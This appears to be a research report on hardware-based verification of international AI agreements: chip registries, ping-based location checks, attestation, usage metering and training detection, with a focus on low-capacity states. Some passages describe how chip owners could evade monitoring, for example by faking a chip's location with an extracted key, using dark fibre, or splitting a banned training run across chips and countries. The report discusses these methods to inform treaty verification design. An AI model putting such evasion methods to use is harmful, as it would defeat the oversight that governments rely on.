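# Can verification built into AI chips make it easier for low-capacity states to join an AI agreement?

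## What joining a verifiable AI agreement asks of a state

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence, but no such treaty is in force. Under most of the proposals, states would limit the training of the most capable AI systems and let other states check that they comply. The proposals differ in how much they would forbid, but most would check compliance by having each member account for its AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. This requires officials who can keep records, visit data centres and enforce rules on companies, and many states have few of them. Chips that report where they are and what they compute might reduce this work. Whether they would help a low-capacity state (one with few officials, little technical expertise or weak means of enforcing rules on companies)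 depends on what the agreement requires of its members.

### Why the proposals count chips

Software is hard to police across borders because anyone can copy a model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why chips, which are physical objects, are easier to regulate. First, large training runs need sites that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders have a chance of detecting them. Second, suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips. Third, a chip's work can be counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP in a training run gives a rough idea of how capable the resulting model can be.

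The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors can in principle follow each new chip from these few factories to its owner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, recommends in its *Summary* of earlier verification research that states track chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI.

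### A draft treaty with low limits

Staff at the same institute have drafted a full treaty, so its duties can be checked clause by clause. The fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) are meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist today.

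The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a member must report it beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Some released models have used more compute than the ban would allow, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

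Limits on training have little effect if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft also requires monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Because chips differ in speed, the draft counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

The figure of 16 fits the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic, and on the assumption that a chip achieves half its top speed, one H100 delivers about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sixteen of them reach the monitoring line after

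10²² ÷ (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. They need two years to reach the prohibition. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore slip past the lower line but would find the upper one impractical. Scher and colleagues had other reasons too. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule spares hobbyists, and clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find, which argues against going lower still. They nonetheless allow that the line may have to drop to eight. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, on the estimate they use, and any limit that counts chips has to chase that trend downwards.

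A threshold of 16 H100 chips reaches well beyond the AI industry. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so two servers are within the limit and a third exceeds it. Scher and colleagues give the example of three such servers in the same building, which form a covered cluster even if the chips don't work together. A university department that buys a third server therefore has a facility that foreign inspectors may visit, whatever it uses the servers for.

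Other proposals would not apply to that department. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues set the lowest. Two of the others also regulate hardware by speed, starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. Drafters could therefore reduce the burden on small states by setting a higher threshold.

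### The duties of a member

A hypothetical state has two commercial data centres with 4,000 H100 AI chips between them, and a university that owns another 24. The government has few officials to spare and none who has inspected a data centre. At the speeds assumed above, the university's chips would take about sixteen months to cross the draft's prohibition line. The 4,000 commercial chips working together would cross it in just under three days, so a treaty with limits like these cannot leave out such a country.

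Other governments cannot easily count the chips from outside either. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. An image classifier they cite found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The imagined state's whole stock of chips would draw about four megawatts, so foreign governments would depend heavily on what the state itself finds and declares.

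The table sets out the usual duties, with the terms of the Scher draft.

| Duty | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Declare facilities | Find every covered cluster within 120 days and place it in a declared site that inspectors can reach |
| Keep a chip registry | List the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips in these clusters; update the list at least every 90 days |
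| Track imports and transfers | Give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and wait for approval; make reasonable efforts to watch chip sales for new clusters; count broken chips as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction |
| Admit inspectors | Accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters; open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection |
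| Identify cloud customers | No explicit duty |
| Report | Announce training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, with code, data and an estimate of total FLOP; acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days |
| Act on violations | Ban and halt training above the limits; penalise prohibited research; protect whistleblowers |

From here on, "chip registry" means a record of each AI chip's identity, owner and approved location that someone updates as chips change hands, move or are scrapped. The imagined state's registry would have only 4,024 entries, which would fit in a modest spreadsheet, but the state would have to work to make sure those entries are accurate.

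The draft's articles give members 120 days to find all covered clusters, but in its appendix on the search, Scher and colleagues expect to register clusters of 100 chips around day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. They rate satellites and power records as useless at that size, and inspections as only somewhat useful. The methods they consider effective are compulsory reporting, payment to owners who come forward, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. The smallest clusters therefore take the most administrative effort per chip, and that effort falls on police, customs and tax offices, the kind of institutions that a low-capacity state is short of.

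Under the draft, owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be especially onerous. Moving the university's three servers would ease the imagined state's burden by cutting the number of sites from three to two. The university would still need written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which 24 chips would exceed in five days. That approval must come from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility.

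Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Miotti and colleagues, include identifying cloud customers. According to Ansari, this means that a company renting out chips verifies who the customer is, who ultimately owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. A customer turned away by one provider can still divide the work among several providers or countries. The Scher draft has no clause on identifying customers, but it makes each member answerable for training by any entity in its jurisdiction. A government could hardly answer for training in two commercial data centres whose operators do not know their customers.

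None of the fifteen articles is devoted to national implementation, so the requirements are scattered among them. Article I obliges each member to prohibit and prevent forbidden development within its borders. Article IX requires a domestic agency, with penalties and new statutes where necessary, but the agency's task is to police restricted research. Article V requires a chip registry but does not specify who compiles it. The members of the Executive Council would pay the Technical Body's regular budget, so a small state owes no dues towards it, and the appendix mentions that a country may enlist outside help in its search for chips. No article sets up aid for a member that lacks the staff to meet these requirements.

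This matters because staying out also has disadvantages. Under the draft, sales of AI chips to non-members face a presumption of denial. Any state that pursues forbidden development, member or not, may face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its hardware. The capacity bar is the administrative and technical ability a state needs to join and meet its duties. A government below it would have to choose between promising what it cannot deliver and losing its supply of chips.

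### How a chip can vouch for itself

Scher and colleagues start with on-site inspectors because they judge that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring. They hope better on-chip mechanisms, which rely on digital signatures, will later reduce the number of visits.

A device that signs messages holds two linked numbers, a private key kept secret in its circuitry and a public key open to everyone. It computes a signature from the message and its private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether the signature matches the message.

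A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how a chip can sign a message and how someone else can check the signature. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the chip computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The person checking it computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5", the numbers would not match. With numbers this small, anyone can find the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split those on ordinary computers.

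Attestation applies the same idea to the state of a machine. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its configuration or its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. An exchange with one of the university's chips might run like this:

1. The verifier, whoever receives and checks the statements, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware. A change to even one character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
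3. The chip signs the fingerprint, its identity and the random number together, and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a good answer and replaying it later. The manufacturer also signs each chip's public key at the factory, so that the verifier can confirm the key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier's confidence in everything the chip reports then depends on the chip's root of trust, which is the key and circuitry that all the other checks rely on.

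Engineers want to add two kinds of evidence. Location verification remotely checks where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known locations. Usage attestation is a signed statement about what a chip has computed, such as the number of operations or the kind of workload.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a present-day chip and use it to fake the chip's location. The verifier would then receive a validly signed statement that the chip was in the university's basement when it was running somewhere else.

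### The argument in four premises

The case for letting chips stand in for officials runs as follows:

1. Registries and inspection are what low-capacity states lack.
2. Chips can supply the same evidence.
3. Other members can trust that evidence, even though the chips sit with the people under scrutiny.
4. Someone else can run the system, on terms the state accepts.

If all these assumptions hold, the imagined state could join with a handful of officials, while 4,024 chips reported to a verifier elsewhere. This conclusion depends on every assumption. If the state mainly lacks courts and police, accurate reports of violations will arrive but nobody will act on them. If the evidence is weaker than an inspection or can be forged, inspectors will still have to come. The government may also refuse to allow a system that only a foreign power can operate.

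No one seems to have published the whole argument, though each part has advocates. On the shortage of state capacity, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) urges governments outside the rich world to build policy expertise through university research centres, fellowships and local think tanks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) calls short-term support unsustainable for the least-developed regions and proposes long-term help with talent, regulatory frameworks and standards. These works support the argument only partly, because they describe a lack of trained people and working rules, and a government without them may be unable to fine a data centre, not just to count its chips.

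The claim that chips can provide the evidence has firmer backing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could provide trustworthy measurements of a workload's size or running time, and location reports that could eventually support agreements on access to advanced hardware. MIRI's *Summary* makes the most direct link to labour, stating that chips that confirm their own location would remove the need for ongoing physical access to data centres. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more guarded about cost in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others will require major investment in new verification infrastructure.

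*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) goes furthest on trust. It proposes that future chips carry a mechanism that would act as a trusted third party between states, with an open design that anyone can audit and an enclosure strong enough to resist a determined government. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for readiness. Chip registries and software-based location tracking still need engineering work, while on-chip FLOP counting and treaty-grade attestation need research and development. Physical inspection is among the mechanisms that states can use now, but a low-capacity state would have trouble staffing it.

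Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to the argument as a whole. Gomes wants checks built into chips so that poorer countries can keep safely using open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would conduct the attestation and settle disputes, and consortia would pool technical expertise. This answers concretely who else could run the system, though Gomes proposes it to protect access to models, not to ease entry into a treaty. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds a reason why a state might accept: an internationally agreed technical approach could help to share AI technology and its benefits more evenly.

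Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that verification needs some participation from the monitored countries, so an outside operator cannot do all of the work for them. Ansari also expects states that import their chips to resist mechanisms that concentrate control in the few chip-producing countries, above all the United States. Many low-capacity states import their chips.

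## How a chip's location is checked from a distance

Someone normally has to visit a chip to confirm that it is where the registry lists it, and low-capacity states have few people to send. The main alternative is to time the chip's replies to a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second cannot be on another continent. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see how quickly it answers.

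### A check on a chip in Kigali

Suppose the university in the earlier example is in Kigali, Rwanda, and a verifier wants to confirm that one of the university's 24 chips is still there. The verifier has a trusted server at a known place in the city, called a landmark server, which sends timed challenges to chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan that draws on interviews with seven academics, describes how such a check could work.

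The chip first connects to the landmark and identifies itself with a certificate from its manufacturer. The landmark then sends a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, and the landmark stops the clock. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot send the answer early to make the chip seem closer than it is. Only the chip holds the key, so a laptop near the landmark cannot answer for a chip in another country unless someone has copied the key. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server carries the messages, and it must pass on only what the AI chip has signed.

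The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result. Congestion and detours can only slow a reply down, so the fastest one gives the best estimate of the distance. Other landmarks in the region run the same test. Each landmark's result defines a circle around it on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

No Rwandan official takes part in these checks. The university has to set its firewall to let the messages through, and the verifier does the rest. Under the plan, the verifier would compare readings over hours or days before flagging a chip, then trace network routes and consult internet providers before anyone opened a formal investigation. People would therefore no longer do the routine checking, and the verifier would judge suspicious readings instead of the state.

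### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing methods. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the options in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an earlier work with the same title as the implementation plan. IAPS estimates that GPS is accurate to roughly 3 to 100 metres in most cases, and timing methods to 10 to 1,000 kilometres. It still prefers timing because GPS is so easy to fake.

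A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so someone with a transmitter can feed the receiver false ones, and the chip would report the wrong place in a validly signed message. IAPS cites one team that built such an attack for about $200, and another, at the University of Texas, that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) also points out that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of data centres.

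Internet addresses are no more reliable, since an owner can route a chip's traffic through a machine in another country. Timing avoids both problems because it relies on the landmark's clock, which the chip's owner doesn't control.

### What a reply time proves

The landmark times the trip to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the chip answers the Kigali landmark in 1 millisecond, it is at most 200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 km away. If the nearest landmark were instead in Nairobi, about 750 km east of Kigali, and the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,000 km of Nairobi, an area that includes Khartoum and Lusaka.

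| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 75 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection. An owner who deliberately delays the replies only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat a circle spanning most of the globe as a sign of tampering. That sign is less useful where connections are poor, because circles there would be very wide even without tampering.

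The table has two columns of distances because signals can travel faster than they do in fibre. Radio signals, including those to and from satellites, travel at close to 300,000 km per second, so an owner with a direct radio link could make a chip seem closer than it is. A verifier who wants a secure bound has to use the last column, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the physical limit. This makes the circle's radius 1.5 times as large and its area 2.25 times as large. When IAPS applied the stricter rule to real ping times, it found that chips in the right place would often respond too slowly to prove their location, perhaps in more than half of cases.

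Real connections add further delay because cables do not run straight. In an example from the same work, a message from Moscow to a server in New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The two cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travels 11,050 km.

The implementation plan deals with this by calibration. Landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the verifier fits a curve giving a maximum distance for each delay that holds for about 95% of the measured pairs. This shrinks the circles to a useful size, but they are no longer guaranteed to contain the chip. An owner could also use dark fibre, which is spare cable without the usual congestion and detours, to exploit the gap between the curve and the physical limit. According to the plan, such attacks are possible in theory but take a lot of money and specialised knowledge.

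### Weaker proof for poorly connected states

One nearby landmark with a good connection can narrow down a chip's location more than a dozen distant ones. Suppose the verifier adds a landmark in Kampala, about 380 km from Kigali, and gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 800 km. Kampala is only about 500 km from Nairobi, so the new circle lies entirely inside the old one and the Nairobi measurement no longer helps locate the chip.

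A landmark in the same city as the chip can still give a poor result. In regions with less developed infrastructure, according to the implementation plan, internet providers may send domestic traffic through points abroad. If the university's provider and the landmark's provider exchanged traffic only in Nairobi, the signal for each measurement would travel the distance between Kigali and Nairobi four times, covering 3,000 km of cable in 15 milliseconds. Measurements from a landmark a few streets from the university could then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km. The plan therefore recommends landmarks with direct connections to the chip users' providers.

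The same chip, with the same key and software, therefore gives much weaker evidence of its location in a poorly connected country unless someone installs suitable landmarks there. The plan is to rent these landmarks from cloud providers, giving priority to countries that import many chips and to the borders of countries under export restrictions. These priorities make sense for catching smugglers, but Rwanda fits neither description. A treaty body would have to decide to cover such places and pay for the landmarks.

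A state would need little to host a landmark, perhaps a machine in a secure room with a good connection, but the verifier has to be sure where that machine is. Researchers often measure the internet from points whose operators report their own locations. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (2024) found that some were thousands of miles from their reported locations. Signals from these points seemed to travel faster than the internet allows, yet in 52% of cases the location was updated only after at least seven weeks of such readings. An error in a landmark's position shifts every circle that depends on it, so landmarks in low-capacity states would need inspecting too, though far less often than chips.

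### Accuracy and cost

Most published accuracy figures are close to 100 km. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a US bill to require location verification for exported chips, gives a median of about 60 miles, or 97 km. The implementation plan cites two experiments. One achieved 100 km accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks, drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. The other, from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), used 450 landmarks in the United States and located machines to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area covered. IAPS mentions recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage.

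Europe and the United States are among the best-connected places in the world, so these results may not carry over to central Africa. Half of all errors are also larger than the median, which doesn't show how large they get. The Foundation for American Innovation nonetheless considers 60 miles precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is a fair description for a chip in the middle of a large country. But a circle with a radius of 60 miles covers more than 29,000 square kilometres, and Rwanda covers only about 26,000, so the circle will cross a border wherever in Rwanda the chip is.

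IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. AI Frontiers reports earlier research showing that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The two estimates may not describe the same network, but if they do, $1 million spread over 500 landmarks and five years is $400 per landmark each year. That might rent a small virtual server, but it would not pay for a guarded machine in a country without cloud data centres, or for anyone to visit it.

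The chips probably need no new hardware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the necessary update would not be much work for Nvidia. Nvidia already has a monitoring tool for its customers, Fleet Intelligence, which could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Which side of the strait?

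A strait about a kilometre wide separates Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. Crossing it and returning adds roughly a hundredth of a millisecond to a signal's travel time, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation in an internet connection's delay.

The border between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor also matters in practice. Johor's data-centre capacity rose from 10 megawatts to more than 1,500 in three years (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, Singapore's interior minister said that servers that may have contained Nvidia chips had been shipped from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that their final destination was unknown (China-Global South Project, *Singapore Probes Final Destination of Possible Nvidia Chip Servers*, 2025).

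Suppose a verifier could locate chips to within 20 miles, a third of the 60-mile median error. Fortune describes a new campus in Malaysia, 40 miles inland from the border crossing to Singapore. A circle with a 20-mile radius around the campus stays in Malaysia, so the verifier could tell that its chips are not in Singapore. A 60-mile radius would reach well into Singapore. For a data centre in Johor Bahru, even 20 miles is too coarse, because the circle would cover much of Singapore.

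An American export official might not mind knowing only that a chip is somewhere within a circle, as long as the circle does not touch China. IAPS considers showing that a chip is outside a restricted country a separate and easier problem than locating it anywhere in the world, which still has several unresolved issues. It thinks chips should probably have the easier feature as soon as possible. But even the easier check can fail near borders. For example, a Russian company could run a chip in Kaliningrad and make it appear to be in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away.

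A treaty verifier needs to know more than the export official does, because if each member must answer for the chips on its territory, the verifier has to know which government to ask. The Scher draft also controls moves within a country. Someone could drive the university's three servers across Kigali to an undeclared building without leaving the circle. The reply times might change and reveal the move, but a change in the network can also alter them.

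Verifiers could improve location checks at borders by installing more landmarks on both sides. The implementation plan also suggests adding satellite positioning at such sites, using signals that the receiver can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, though the owners would have to install antennas. Neither the plan nor IAPS offers a way to detect a move across town as dependably as a visit would.

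### Pings compared with inspections

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, have made the most direct comparison between timing and visits. They wanted to know how BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, could best find smuggled chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, explained the work to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

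They first reviewed five kinds of check: in-person visits, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network addresses and pings. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person visits and pings met all four conditions. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate enough or could not be verified.

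The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET recommends a ping system with a few physical inspections alongside it. Feldgoise considers inspections especially useful for following up, and told Tavenner that pings still have serious limitations.

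The result is strong evidence that pings are the cheaper way to find smuggled chips, since it held in every scenario the team tried. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because a chip can be used to break the rules without leaving the country. Comparing results per dollar also leaves out how long each method takes to set up, which matters to a low-capacity state. Money from abroad can pay for landmarks almost at once, while training inspectors takes years. Pings may therefore help such a state more than the cost comparison suggests.

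The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), BIS has too small a budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the agency has no idea which chips abroad to investigate first. Even a country-level location would let it separate the chips that are very likely compliant from the rest. Avellar recommends using pings as a first test, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage the scene or fake the video with AI.

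Avellar also proposes that export controls could serve as a trial for future international agreements on AI. If those agreements follow this pattern, a low-capacity state would have far fewer visits to arrange, but it would still need someone who can get into a data centre when a chip's response looks suspicious.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot respond to a ping while it is packed in a crate. Avellar notes that timing gives little information during shipping and warehousing, which is when smugglers may divert chips. US authorities have secretly put separate location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a news report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

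After installation, a chip may stop responding because its owner has switched it off, sold it, scrapped it or disconnected it from the internet, and the verifier cannot tell which. A chip that is off does no harm under a treaty that limits training, but a disconnected one may be training a model. The implementation plan would therefore require owners to report resales and scrapped chips, so verification would still need some of the paperwork and someone to enforce it.

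Some data centres stay offline permanently for security. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the US bill, suggests periodic on-site audits for these. A member with many such sites would save little labour by using pings. Chips from manufacturers that do not build in the feature would also need inspections.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore, which might be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The implementation plan does not cover remote users. Avellar proposes that exporters check who owns a buyer's business before the sale, but does not consider this suitable for continuous monitoring. The 4,000 commercial chips in the imagined state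 could therefore pass every location check while a customer abroad used them for a training run that the treaty forbids.

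## How a chip reports what it has been used for

To catch that customer, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips computed. AI chips on sale today can prove their identity and which firmware they run. To enforce a treaty that limits training, the verifier also has to establish how much computation went into a model and whether the training run that took place is the one the owner declared. The table lists four kinds of report. Only the first exists today, and the other three are forms of usage attestation.

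| Report | What goes in | What the chip signs | What the verifier learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | The chip's built-in key, firmware and settings | A fingerprint of the firmware and settings | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Everything the chip computes |
| Metering | Counts of operations, clock cycles or energy | A total for a given period | Roughly how much the chip computed | The code, the data, the model and its purpose |
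| Workload classification | Readings such as power, temperature and memory use | The readings, or a label such as "training" | What kind of work the chip was probably doing | The code, the data and the model |
| Proof of training | Snapshots of the model during training, with the code and data | Fingerprints of the snapshots | Whether the declared code and data produced this model | Nothing from whoever repeats the training; everything from everyone else |

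### What chips on sale can prove

Nvidia runs online services that check signatures from its data-centre chips to verify the chips' identity and firmware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the verifier has to trust Nvidia's own keys for this.

Attestation can also cover the customer's software. In a mode called confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a customer's program and data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software present at launch, and the AI chip releases its encryption keys only after the attestation has passed. A treaty body could use this to confirm that a data centre had launched an approved training program that logs its own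 work. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that this does not prevent the owner from running other software without the logging.

Confidential computing can now cover several AI chips in a server, so Ansari's April 2026 description of it as confined to one chip at a time is out of date. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the H100's generation can assign all the chips in a server to one customer, and Blackwell can also divide a server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight chips. The protection does not yet extend to networks between servers. If the 4,000 commercial chips in the imagined state sit in servers of eight, the verifier would get 500 separate attestations and could not tell from them which servers were training the same model.

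Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence comes closer to a usage report. It gathers each chip's utilisation, memory traffic and power draw, and cryptographically checks the firmware, according to Converge Digest. But the service is opt-in, and the usage readings come from software on the host computer, which the chip's owner controls. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says the firmware check, known as attestation, works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation. The imagined state's data centres could therefore already send a foreign verifier detailed usage data from their H100s, but the verifier would have to trust the owners that it was accurate.

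### Why one chip's meter is not enough

A treaty would need a usage meter that the chip's owner cannot adjust. Ansari reports that H100s already contain counters for operations, data transfers and power. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a stronger version, in which a protected part of the chip takes the measurements and signs them with the chip's private key.

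The designers also have to decide what to count. Clock cycles are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with, but they measure only how much work the chip could have done. A verifier who multiplied cycles by the chip's top speed would overestimate the work of a chip running at 40% of that speed by a factor of 2.5.

Even a perfect count has a more basic limitation. Say the customer abroad rents all 4,000 commercial chips for one training run. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the run achieves 40% of that, a typical sort of shortfall because chips spend time waiting for data. Together they deliver

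4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and they reach the Scher draft's prohibition line of 10²⁴ FLOP after

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁸) = 625,000 seconds, or 7.2 days.

(The earlier figure of just under three days assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed.)

Over that week each chip's meter records 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is a fortieth of the draft's reporting threshold, and one chip alone would need 79 years at this rate to reach the prohibited amount. The meters would show the same figures if 4,000 customers had each rented one chip for a separate small job. A limit on each chip's reading would not distinguish these cases, so someone has to add up the readings and find out which chips were working together.

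A government also cannot do this with its own country's readings alone. If the customer rented 2,000 chips in the imagined state and 2,000 in a neighbouring one, each country's total would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the prohibited amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run between them. Ansari cites startups that have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging results only every 38 minutes. An international body should therefore add up the readings, which spares a small state a job it could not do properly even with a large staff.

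A simple total would also include permitted work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model. To deal with this, Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify* that each data centre account for its chips' time and show that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. The forbidden run takes about 694,000 chip-hours. The 4,000 chips supply 2.88 million in a 30-day month, so if the owners can explain 90% of them, the remaining 288,000 are too few for the run. But after three months the unexplained hours add up to 864,000, which is enough. The accounts would therefore have to be nearly complete, or the verifier would need other evidence.

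Measuring a machine's electricity use from outside would not fill the gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden computation larger than the machine's total declared capacity.

### Telling training from other work

Training leaves physical traces. To answer a question, a chip only runs the model forwards. In training, it also works backwards through the model to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward run and uses more energy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a computer could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second.

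Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, covering training, use of finished AI models, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time, without access to the code, data or AI model. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training.

At those error rates, if the two commercial data centres ran 1,000 ordinary jobs in a month, the classifier would wrongly flag about 31 of them as training, and someone would have to ask the operators about each one. The verifier can lower that number by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss more real training. A verifier would also want fresh samples from each new generation of chips, although a classifier trained on only one model of data-centre chip was still more than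 90% accurate on other models.

The result also depends on hardware that stops the owner from altering the readings. Even a correct label is of little use by itself, because the Scher draft permits small training runs. The verifier needs to combine it with a meter and a record of which chips were connected.

### Checking that a declared run took place

An owner could pass a metering check by describing one large training run as several unrelated small ones. To catch this, the verifier has to examine the training itself. Ansari describes a method proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which the chip's firmware saves fingerprints of the model's weights at intervals during training. The owner later hands over the weights from two of these points, with the code and data used between them. The verifier repeats that stretch of training from the first set of weights and checks whether it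 produces the second.

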